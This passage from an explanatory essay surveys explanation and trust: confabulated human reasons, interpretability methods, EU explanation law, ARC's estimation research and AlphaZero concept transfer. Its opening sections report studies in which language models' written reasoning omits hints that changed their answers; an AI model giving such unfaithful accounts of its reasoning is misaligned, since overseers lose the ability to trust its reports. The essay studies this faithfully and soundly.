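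The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which describe how people add and could not have described how its own network does. Its answer resembles those of the shoppers, who gave the usual sort of reason for preferring a pair of stockings. The explanation is a good argument that the sum is 95, and a child could learn from it, but it is false as a description of what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation through a simplified substitute for the model, so they may have missed part of it.

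Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. In cases where the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned using the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

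Two studies from 2026 extended this work to a range of models that anyone can download. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, and counted separately whether the reasoning and the final answer mentioned the hint:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
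| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A user who sees only the final answer would therefore learn of the hint in about a third of cases, while one who also reads the reasoning would see it mentioned in nearly nine out of ten. These figures can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' much lower result, because the 2026 study searched the reasoning for keywords. A keyword search can count reasoning such as "the user thinks it is B, but I should check", which mentions the hint without identifying it as the reason for the answer.

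Estimates of how often models acknowledge a hint's influence depend heavily on the method of counting. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two methods to the same outputs. A language model acting as judge found that 69.7% acknowledged the influence, while a method that relied partly on keywords gave a figure of 82.6%. The gap was largest for hints that gave a user's opinion, where the judge's figure was 43 percentage points lower. Models also acknowledged hints that put social pressure on them less often than hints that involved breaking rules. Written reasoning often leaves out something that affected the answer, but the rate is uncertain.

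These tests used hints that a model can follow without working anything out, so it has no need to write about them. In 2025, METR tried hints that a model could use only after a long calculation, and the models nearly always wrote the calculation out. Written reasoning is therefore more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer than when the model could have answered without it.

### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

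Asking people for their reasons can also make their judgments worse, as Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found in 1991. They asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams, which trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who did the unrelated task (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), but only 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons.

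Wilson and Schooler thought students came up with reasons that were easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumpiness, and then changed their ratings to fit. But the sample was small, and a student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily mistaken about what she likes. In 1993 Wilson and colleagues avoided the second problem by letting students choose a poster to take home and asking them later how satisfied they were with it. Students who first wrote down their reasons more often chose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and were less pleased with their choice three weeks later.

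Describing something can also interfere with recognising it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber's face were about 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a set of photographs.

Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2014. In 31 laboratories, participants described the robber immediately after the video, and they identified him only 4 percentage points less often than people who had listed American states and their capitals. In 22 laboratories, they waited 20 minutes before describing him, and the difference was 16 points. The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing and is probably usually smaller than the original study suggested. Because the robber was in every set of photographs,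 the experiments cannot show whether describing him weakened people's memory or just made them more reluctant to choose anyone. That reluctance would be an advantage if the police had arrested the wrong man.

The experiments with faces, jam and posters are only weak evidence that giving reasons would harm an expert's judgement. Describing a face is not the same as giving a reason, and judging jam or posters is unlike making a medical diagnosis. Wilson also found in 1989 that explaining an attitude changed it less in people who knew a lot about the subject. The experiments do suggest letting people judge first and explain afterwards, but a reason that someone thinks of later is less likely to be what led to the judgement.

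### Kulveit's case against demanding reasons

Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, argues that a strong expectation that people justify their views can make them think less well. His main example is AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. It chose moves by searching through possible continuations, which a person could read as a sequence of positions, and by using a neural network to judge how promising each position looked. The network had learned from an enormous number of games and could not give reasons for its judgements. Kulveit, who works on AI safety, thinks that much human expertise is like the network. His argument can be set out as follows:

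1. Many of the best judgements come from a process that has absorbed a great many cases, and the people who make them cannot break that process down into steps.
2. The reasons people state come from a partly separate process, which looks for arguments in favour of a conclusion they have already reached.
3. If people must always justify such judgements, they will therefore often invent reasons.
4. An invented reason is often worse than the judgement it is meant to support. A listener may accept the judgement on bad grounds, or refute the reason and persuade the speaker to abandon a good judgement.
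5. People who rely only on what they can justify also use their trained judgement less. A Go master who always played the move he could best defend would be a weaker player.
6. So, where trained judgement is better than explicit argument, a strong demand for reasons makes people's conclusions worse.

The studies of shoppers and language models support premise 2, and the jam experiment gives some support to premise 5. Premise 4 depends on the judgement being good to begin with. Suppose a manager feels that a job applicant "won't fit in", and gives as the reason that she has changed jobs too often. A colleague points out that the manager hired two men last year who had changed jobs more often. The company might lose by ignoring the manager's feeling if it reflects long experience of who does well in the job, but if it reflects a prejudice, asking for a reason has helped to expose it. The company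 can't work out which it is from Kulveit's argument alone.

Kulveit suggests that people describe the experience behind their judgement and how accurate it has been, rather than just say "trust me". In his example, a person feels that a friend would not benefit from a particular system for organising tasks. When asked why, the person could cite a Twitter discussion about similar methods failing in studies. If the questioner replies that those studies are weak, the person may drop the objection, although the studies were never the reason for it. Kulveit thinks the person should instead say that he cannot explain the feeling, that it probably comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time.

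This is outcome evidence, and it needs the same scrutiny as any other record. If 70% of people give up the system whatever their character, someone who predicted failure for everybody would be right 70% of the time. An intuition that is right in "more than half" of cases might do worse than that. People also remember their successes better than their failures, so a written record would be much stronger evidence than a recollection. Kulveit's version is still an improvement, because it leads the listener to ask how good the speaker's judgement is, which had nothing to do with whether the studies on Twitter were weak.

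A reader who commented on *Limits to Legibility* described another alternative to inventing a reason. When he does not understand a chess program's solution to a puzzle, he plays the move he would have preferred, and the program's replies show him that it loses. He then has to work out for himself what general idea he was missing. The method requires no introspection or invented reasons, but it does require an opponent that can quickly show what would have happened, which doctors and investors seldom have.

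### What a checkable argument makes possible

Kulveit was partly responding to Elizabeth, a blogger who checks the claims in non-fiction books. *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), a post on her blog Aceso Under Glass, praises arguments whose important claims are easy to find and check. Such an argument can still be wrong, but people can say where it goes wrong. If someone says he believes Y because of X, a critic can examine X. If he gives no reason, the critic has to imagine and answer every reason he might have.

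Elizabeth thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck is wrong about how praise affects children, but commends how Dweck presents her evidence. Dweck reports exactly what researchers told the children, such as "You must be smart at these problems" or "You must have worked hard at these problems". One critic could therefore object that a change of a few words was too small to have such large effects, and Elizabeth could object that the researchers had lied to the children about their scores.

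Elizabeth's contrasting example comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. She says health authorities claimed that the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, but did not say where that limit came from. A researcher eventually spent dozens or even hundreds of hours tracing the limit, which probably came from studies of tuberculosis, a disease that has to get deeper into the lungs than most. A citation would have let others find the mistake much sooner, because they could have checked the reason long before anyone had a good record of outcomes.

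The two writers disagree less than their titles suggest. Elizabeth warns against demanding too much of this kind of clarity, and Kulveit thinks society would benefit from somewhat more of it. A statement such as "I have made 200 of these predictions, and here they are" would satisfy both, since a critic can check the predictions. Cases are difficult when a person has neither an argument nor a record that others can check.

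Kulveit thinks that some disagreements about the dangers of AI come down to intuitions like those of a Go master. A commenter objected that Go masters have won many games, which gave them the chance to develop good intuitions and lets others check that they did. Someone who predicts how future AI systems will behave has had far less opportunity for either. Another commenter replied that people can look at such a person's past research and at whether he made good arguments before others did. That is a reasonable test, but it relies on arguments that other people could follow, so it would not help to assess someone who had only reported his intuitions.

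A third commenter worried that people may switch between the two defences. They cite their record when asked for an argument, but when their record is criticised, they say past mistakes are irrelevant and critics should address the argument. People can prevent this by deciding in advance which kind of evidence a claim depends on.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying mistakes in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions served them well. In 2009 they published a joint paper on when to trust such intuitions. They agreed on two conditions:

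- The environment must be regular enough that cues available to the expert reliably indicate what will happen or what to do.
- The expert must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback on whether she was right.

They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel equally sure when neither condition holds.

Chess satisfies both conditions, and so do some kinds of nursing. Klein's collaborators interviewed nurses who cared for premature babies and could often recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test confirmed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Interviews about particular cases then revealed a number of signs, some of which had not appeared in medical publications. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses' judgements deserved trust before anyone had put these signs into words, but putting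 them into words allowed new nurses to learn them and researchers to test them.

Picking individual shares and predicting political events several years ahead fail the first condition, at least for most people who try. Kahneman and Klein did not think experience would help much in such fields, because there is too little to learn. An expert may also meet the conditions for one part of her job but not another. A psychotherapist finds out within seconds how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never find out how the patient is doing ten years later.

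People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions came true because he was infecting people. The model that causes doctors to withdraw intensive care likewise helped to produce its own excellent record.

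An expert can meet the two conditions without giving a reason for her judgement. The conditions concern how she acquired her intuition, which makes them close to Kulveit's proposal. They are most useful when nobody has kept a record of her judgements, because they indicate whether she is likely to have learned anything. A good record is better evidence, since someone can practise for years in a regular environment and still not become skilled.

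### Reasons owed to a person

A customer who is refused a loan may be entitled to know why, even if the bank has excellent evidence that its model predicts who will repay. Her claim concerns how the bank should treat her, which is a separate question from whether its prediction is warranted. Explaining a decision also doesn't show that the prediction behind it is warranted. A bank that refused everyone born on a Tuesday could explain each decision perfectly, but its explanation would give no reason to believe that those customers would fail to repay.

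Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes that an explanation may serve. The first is to justify using a model at all, which depends largely on the model's overall record, and experts can judge that on the public's behalf. The second is to tell a person what she could change to get a better decision next time, which Huang and Grote call recourse. The third is to give her grounds for demanding that someone reverse a decision already made. An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another. For example, an applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview knows what to do next year, but not whether the company treated her fairly.

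In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. But according to an Austrian court, the information the customer eventually received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

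*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, reports that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Supplying the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

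The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so the company may not offer a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result, as the shoppers did for their stockings. This standard is stricter than one a customer could usually enforce against a human clerk, who may not know their own real reasons. Huang and Grote note that some critics regard such differences as an unfair double standard. One reply is that the bank can test a program in a way it cannot test a clerk, by changing one entry on the form, running the program again and seeing whether the decision changes.

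Such tests produce what researchers call counterfactual explanations, for example that the bank would have approved a loan if the customer's income had been $5,000 higher. They are easy to understand, and nobody needs to look inside the model to produce them. Huang and Grote doubt that they help much in challenging a decision. Suppose the bank has mistakenly recorded another person's unpaid debt under the customer's name. Even if a higher income would have compensated for the debt, telling her so would not alert her to the mistake. She would need to see the data, which the GDPR gives her a separate right to do. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, so that she could ask what would have happened without any debts.

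Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The article covers most of the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk. These include employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, notes that the article also applies when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to those made without human involvement.

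Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments that the Council of the EU (2026) adopted in June postpone until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use by that date unless the design later changes significantly, though operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this means that a person rejected by a bank using an older system could lack the new right, though she would keep her rights under the GDPR.

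### What a duty to explain can cost

Neither law bans opaque models as such. A company can often find out by testing which data affected a decision, and Article 86 concerns the system's role rather than its internal calculations. But the Court also held that a company must explain its system even if the system is complex. If a model combines thousands of details in a way that no short account could describe truthfully, the company may have to choose a simpler model, even one that makes more mistakes.

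Suppose a lender assesses 10,000 applicants. An opaque model would decide 91% of the cases correctly, and a simpler model that the lender can explain would decide 88% correctly, so the opaque model would make 900 mistakes and the simpler one 1,200. If explanations help applicants get 400 of those 1,200 mistakes corrected, 800 remain, and requiring explanations has made the decisions more accurate overall. If applicants get only 200 corrected, 1,000 remain, and the requirement has made the decisions less accurate.

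The second result is quite possible. Applicants have no motive to challenge a loan the lender should have refused, and some will win appeals they ought to lose. A legislature could still think the loss worth accepting, because people who understand the decisions that affect them can plan their lives better and can object to a rule that is accurate but unfair. The same trade would be harder to defend in breast screening, because a woman whose cancer goes undetected gains little from an explanation.

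## Whether looking inside a model supplies warrant

A bank that wants to understand how a model reaches its decisions has three options. It can use a *readable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a short list of rules. It can keep an opaque model, train a simpler one to imitate it, and read the simpler one. Or it can ask researchers to study the opaque model's own computation. They often look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that produces some behaviour, and try to work out what each piece does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this work, describes the aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information, as well as identifying what information it holds.

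### Readable models and imitations

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and to use readable ones instead. One of her examples is a short set of rules that serves as an alternative to COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On records from a Florida county, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use more than a hundred pieces of information.

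Rudin expects such rules to exist because, if many different models fit the same records about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The pneumonia research supports her, because Caruana's team eventually built a readable model about as accurate as the best opaque ones. Her case is weaker for images, since nobody can write a short rule about millions of pixels. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples, but an opaque network still computes how similar the parts are.

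Rudin rejects explaining a model by building an imitation of it. If the imitation always agreed with the original, a bank could use it instead of the original, but if it agrees only 90% of the time, it misdescribes the decision for a tenth of customers. Even when the two agree, they may do so for different reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them. Rudin objects that this does not show that COMPAS uses race, because its scores may depend on age in a way the formula could not represent.

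Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in 2021. A doctor who reads an explanation from a model that imitates the opaque one still acts on the opaque model's output, so she may feel that she understands a decision when she doesn't. Two very similar patients can also receive the same prediction with different explanations. Babic and colleagues concluded that regulators should generally judge medical AI by its safety and effectiveness in testing, and not require explanations of this kind.

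The dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because every useful explanation leaves something out. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, point out that the most faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description of it, which nobody could understand. An imitation of the bank's network that is wrong about a tenth of customers could still give an auditor a rough idea of how the bank treats people, provided she knows the error rate. It would be much less useful to a customer who wants to know about her own application.

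A readable model avoids these problems, but reading it shows only what it will do. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma was readable, but nobody could tell from the rule alone that it was dangerous. Someone can likewise understand Rudin's rules without knowing whether they would work in another state or whether arrests are a good measure of crime.

### Whether anyone needs to look

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that people use the word "interpretability" without a clear meaning and want interpretability mainly for ends they can often reach in other ways. For example, a bank can check whether its model discriminates by examining the training data and comparing the model's decisions about different groups of customers.

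Krishnan is right that understanding a model is not the only way to test it. But the bank can compare only the groups it thinks of. If an inspection showed that the model relied heavily on the time of day at which people applied, the bank might think to test whether the model was penalising night-shift workers, a group that appears in none of its records.

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold algorithms to a higher standard than they hold one another. People accept a judge's reasons, which refer to her beliefs and aims, without asking her to describe her brain activity, even though unconscious biases may have affected her decision. Zerilli and colleagues thought the same general kind of explanation should be enough for algorithms.

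Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. One reason to agree with them is that copies of a model make the same mistakes. When radiologists have different blind spots, a second reader will often catch what the first one missed, but a second copy of a program won't. If a hundred hospitals install the same program, its blind spot affects patients at all of them. This makes it worth spending more effort on finding a program's weaknesses, whether by inspection or by testing.

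### When a reliable model has a faithful explanation

Scientists sometimes want a model to teach them about the world as well as make predictions. They train a network until it is reliable, obtain a faithful explanation of what it relies on, and infer that these features matter in nature too. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails, however reliable the model and however faithful the explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

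1. Whether a model is reliable depends on whether its predictions match what happens.
2. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on whether it matches the model.
3. Two models can predict equally well, and have equally faithful explanations, although only one of them works in the way the world does.
4. So reliability and faithfulness cannot show a scientist which of these models she has.
5. So they do not justify a claim about the world's causal structure without further evidence.

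Some networks learned to recognise COVID-19 partly from the lettering on chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the left-or-right marker between an infected patient's image and a healthy patient's, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The explanation that pointed to the marker was therefore faithful, but it presented the marker in the same way as a cloudy patch in the lung. Radiologists could tell which was a sign of disease because they already knew about lungs and X-rays.

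In that case, images from other hospitals exposed the problem. Oh and Jin also consider a feature that accompanies the disease wherever anyone can test. Suppose infected patients always lie differently on the table, and one network relies on their lungs while another relies on their posture. The two make the same predictions about every available patient, so testing more such patients won't distinguish them. Their predictions would differ for a sick patient who lay like a healthy one. If no such patient turns up, someone must create the case, perhaps by having a ward position everyone the same way, but nobody would do that without first suspecting that posture was a problem.

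Oh and Jin think the gap remains even if a model is right about every possible case. A clockwork model of the solar system might predict every eclipse, and an engineer could describe its gears perfectly without learning that gravity holds the planets in their orbits. Building known causes into a model does not close the gap either, because the scientist has then supplied the causal claim herself. She also learns nothing from the model about the finer mechanism she left it to fill in.

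The first premise holds for records of passive observation, but a record can also include experiments, such as drug trials, whose outcomes are evidence about causes. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, success under a large enough range of changes would also be evidence about causes. Oh and Jin can accept this, because they count interventions on the world as evidence from outside the model. Their conclusion then amounts to the claim that scientists need experiments to establish causes. A careful tester may already have done some of those experiments to measure reliability.

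The step from 4 to 5 is more doubtful. Oh and Jin say that if a belief's credentials would be just as good when the belief was false, they cannot justify it when it is true. This is too strict, because a positive test can be good evidence of a disease even though healthy people sometimes test positive. If researchers had followed up 100 features that reliable models relied on, and experiments had confirmed that 60 were causes, they would have outcome evidence about the practice of learning from models. That evidence would give them some reason to believe that the next such feature was a cause before testing it.

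Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest hypotheses worth testing, and that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions without any account of why it works. Their argument therefore doesn't count against a hospital that uses a well-tested network only for diagnosis.

### More than 45,000 explanations of one network

So far the explanation has been faithful by assumption. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a faithful explanation pick out only one. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this. One could check whether either input is 1 and rule out the case where both are, or one could look separately for "only A" and "only B":

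| A | B | Either | Both | Only A | Only B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers are the same, but the intermediate steps differ, so we should be able to find out which steps the network takes. Méloux and colleagues first listed every circuit in the network, ran each one alone, and found 85 that computed the answer perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each of what their neurons were doing, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

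They also started from the other direction, with two candidate methods, and searched for neurons that tracked the steps of each. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted. Both methods passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced that number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

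These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same method and only locate it in different neurons. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from such small networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

How much it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict the network's answers can use any explanation that predicts them correctly. Physicists similarly have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and give identical predictions. But if an engineer disables a circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour, another circuit may still be able to produce it.

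### Tests for an explanation

Several methods of interpreting networks produce plausible explanations even when a network's weights are still random and there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and comparing it with specific alternatives.

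Schuster and Boge propose two requirements for explanation methods. A single method should give similar explanations of similar cases and different explanations of different ones. Different methods with the same purpose should agree about the same case, without agreeing about everything. Popular methods often fail these requirements. Many of the heat maps that mark the important parts of a picture look much the same for trained and untrained networks. In one of Rudin's examples, a network's heat map explaining why a photograph shows a husky closely resembles its map explaining why the same photograph shows a flute. Two other common methods, SHAP and LIME, score how much each input contributed to a prediction, and in some studies they rarely agreed.

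The requirement that methods agree is hard to reconcile with the results for "exclusive or". If 85 circuits all work, two sound methods might each find a different one, so their disagreement would not prove that either was mistaken. Agreement would not prove them right either, since methods can share a fault. Schuster and Boge recognise that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and they leave later research to determine how often explanations that meet their requirements are right. There is more reason to trust an explanation if it lets people do something better than they could without it.

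### Turning an explanation into a proof

One such gain is a shorter proof that a model works. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, which proves how accurate a model is without anyone understanding it. On average, the models were right on about 99.92% of sequences.

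The researchers then worked out how the models do it. A model gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and copies the numbers with the most weight. If the sequence contains 50 and 51, 51 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This makes a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model is right about certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the more varied sequences built from the same numbers. A computer then has to consider a multiple of 64³ cases instead of 64⁴, and can reuse much of the calculation. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simplified descriptions:

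| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also simplify parts of the model | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, ignoring that some parts barely vary | 34.9% | 2 million |

The proofs in the last two rows are about equally long, but knowing which parts of the model barely vary doubles the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of a given type tended to guarantee more for models that fitted the simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity, however those explanations were produced.

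The short proofs are an inefficient way to find out how accurate these models are. Testing a few thousand random sequences would give very good reason to believe that a model was right more than 99% of the time. A proof removes the small chance that the sample was misleading, but its main use here is to measure the explanation.

The method also becomes harder to apply as networks grow. A proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying several parts of the model separately, each with a small error. Because these errors could reinforce one another, the proof had to allow for a combined error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and so it guaranteed almost nothing. Their models had only one layer, whereas large language models have dozens, so unexplained errors can build up in many more places.

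### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, hopes to avoid this difficulty by seeking good estimates instead of proofs. It wants to use the numbers inside a network to estimate how the network behaves, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would allow with the same amount of computing.

A single neuron shows how this could work. Suppose it outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.06, and reducing the typical error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 inputs.

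A network combines the outputs of many neurons and passes them to the next layer, which makes the calculation harder. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the average of each neuron's output, how much the output varies and how it correlates with the outputs of other neurons. They can also track further quantities, called cumulants, that measure how far the outputs depart from a bell curve. They update all of these from one layer to the next without running any inputs through the network.

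In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, sampling would have needed around 1,000 times as much computing to match the best versions of this method. With four hidden layers, it would have needed between 10 and 100 times as much. With eight, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough precision, the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers a somewhat different kind of neuron from those in their main experiments.

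The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would cross a high threshold, using about as much computing as running 5,695 random inputs. For events rarer than 1 in 5,695, sampling on that scale is worse than guessing zero. Their method's typical error was below 30% even for events a hundred times rarer, about 1 in 570,000. If a method like this worked on real systems, it could provide evidence about failures too rare for any test to produce, such as the aircraft software failures that worried Butler and Finelli.

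So far, the method of Wu and colleagues works on networks with random weights and inputs that follow a known mathematical distribution. Training introduces structure that the method's assumptions do not allow for. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. They also do not know how to match sampling in very deep or very narrow networks. Their comparisons count calculations rather than running time, and their current program spends most of its running time on minor steps that they expect to be able to speed up.

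In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post on ARC's website, one of its researchers describes the attitude behind the work as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. He asks what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 100 of them and finds that 60 do, sampling suggests 60%. He instead assumes at the start that even and odd counts are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The checks then change the estimate only for those 100 numbers, so the estimate for the whole range stays almost exactly at 50%, which is close to the truth.

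The estimate is only as good as its starting assumptions. ARC answers that whenever they fail, some structure explains the failure, and someone could add it to the calculation. For trained networks, the researcher hopes to detect this structure as training creates it, because someone could in principle scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody could find the structure afterwards. He admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. ARC also hopes to detect when a model produces a good result for the wrong reasons, but he says he cannot explain how that would work.

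Wu and colleagues know their estimates are good because they compared them with about 17 billion random samples. Even if the research succeeds, people would have to trust the method on failures too rare to appear in any feasible sample, though its record came entirely from more common events. Unlike Norman, who could not explain his clairvoyance, they would have a mathematical account of why the method should still work, but they would need reason to believe that the account's assumptions held for the network being studied.

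### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An explanation can also be valuable if it lets people learn a skill from a model. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many concepts familiar to human players could be recovered from its network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked.

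When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the line it preferred and some that it rejected, and searched for a pattern of activity in the network that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. Each pattern was a candidate concept, and positions in which it separated good lines from bad ones served as examples. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on these examples. They kept only the concepts that were new to it and that it could learn, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because these did not fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

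Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave them no names or written descriptions of the concepts. All four did better afterwards:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
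|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

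The study is too small to establish how much people can learn this way. It also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions, so the four players may have learned to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison only on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved more from examples of a concept than from random positions. That makes it more likely that the concepts contain something worth learning, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters learned it.

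AlphaZero's games were enough to show that it plays well. The explanation came years later and taught people some of its skill, mostly through examples, because the researchers found the concepts hard to describe in words without oversimplifying them. AlphaZero was so much stronger than the players that the researchers could count its choice as the correct answer to each puzzle. If they taught doctors a diagnostic model's concepts in the same way, they would need to find out separately which patients had the disease. Otherwise, the doctors might only learn to repeat the model's mistakes.

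## Learning systems that keep methods because they work

A program that learns from experience has to keep some of the rules it forms and discard the rest. In the 1980s, researchers tried two opposite ways of choosing, though each eventually borrowed from the other. In explanation-based learning, a program kept a rule once it could prove from what it already knew that the rule was correct. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, scored rules by the results of using them.

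### Learning a rule from one example

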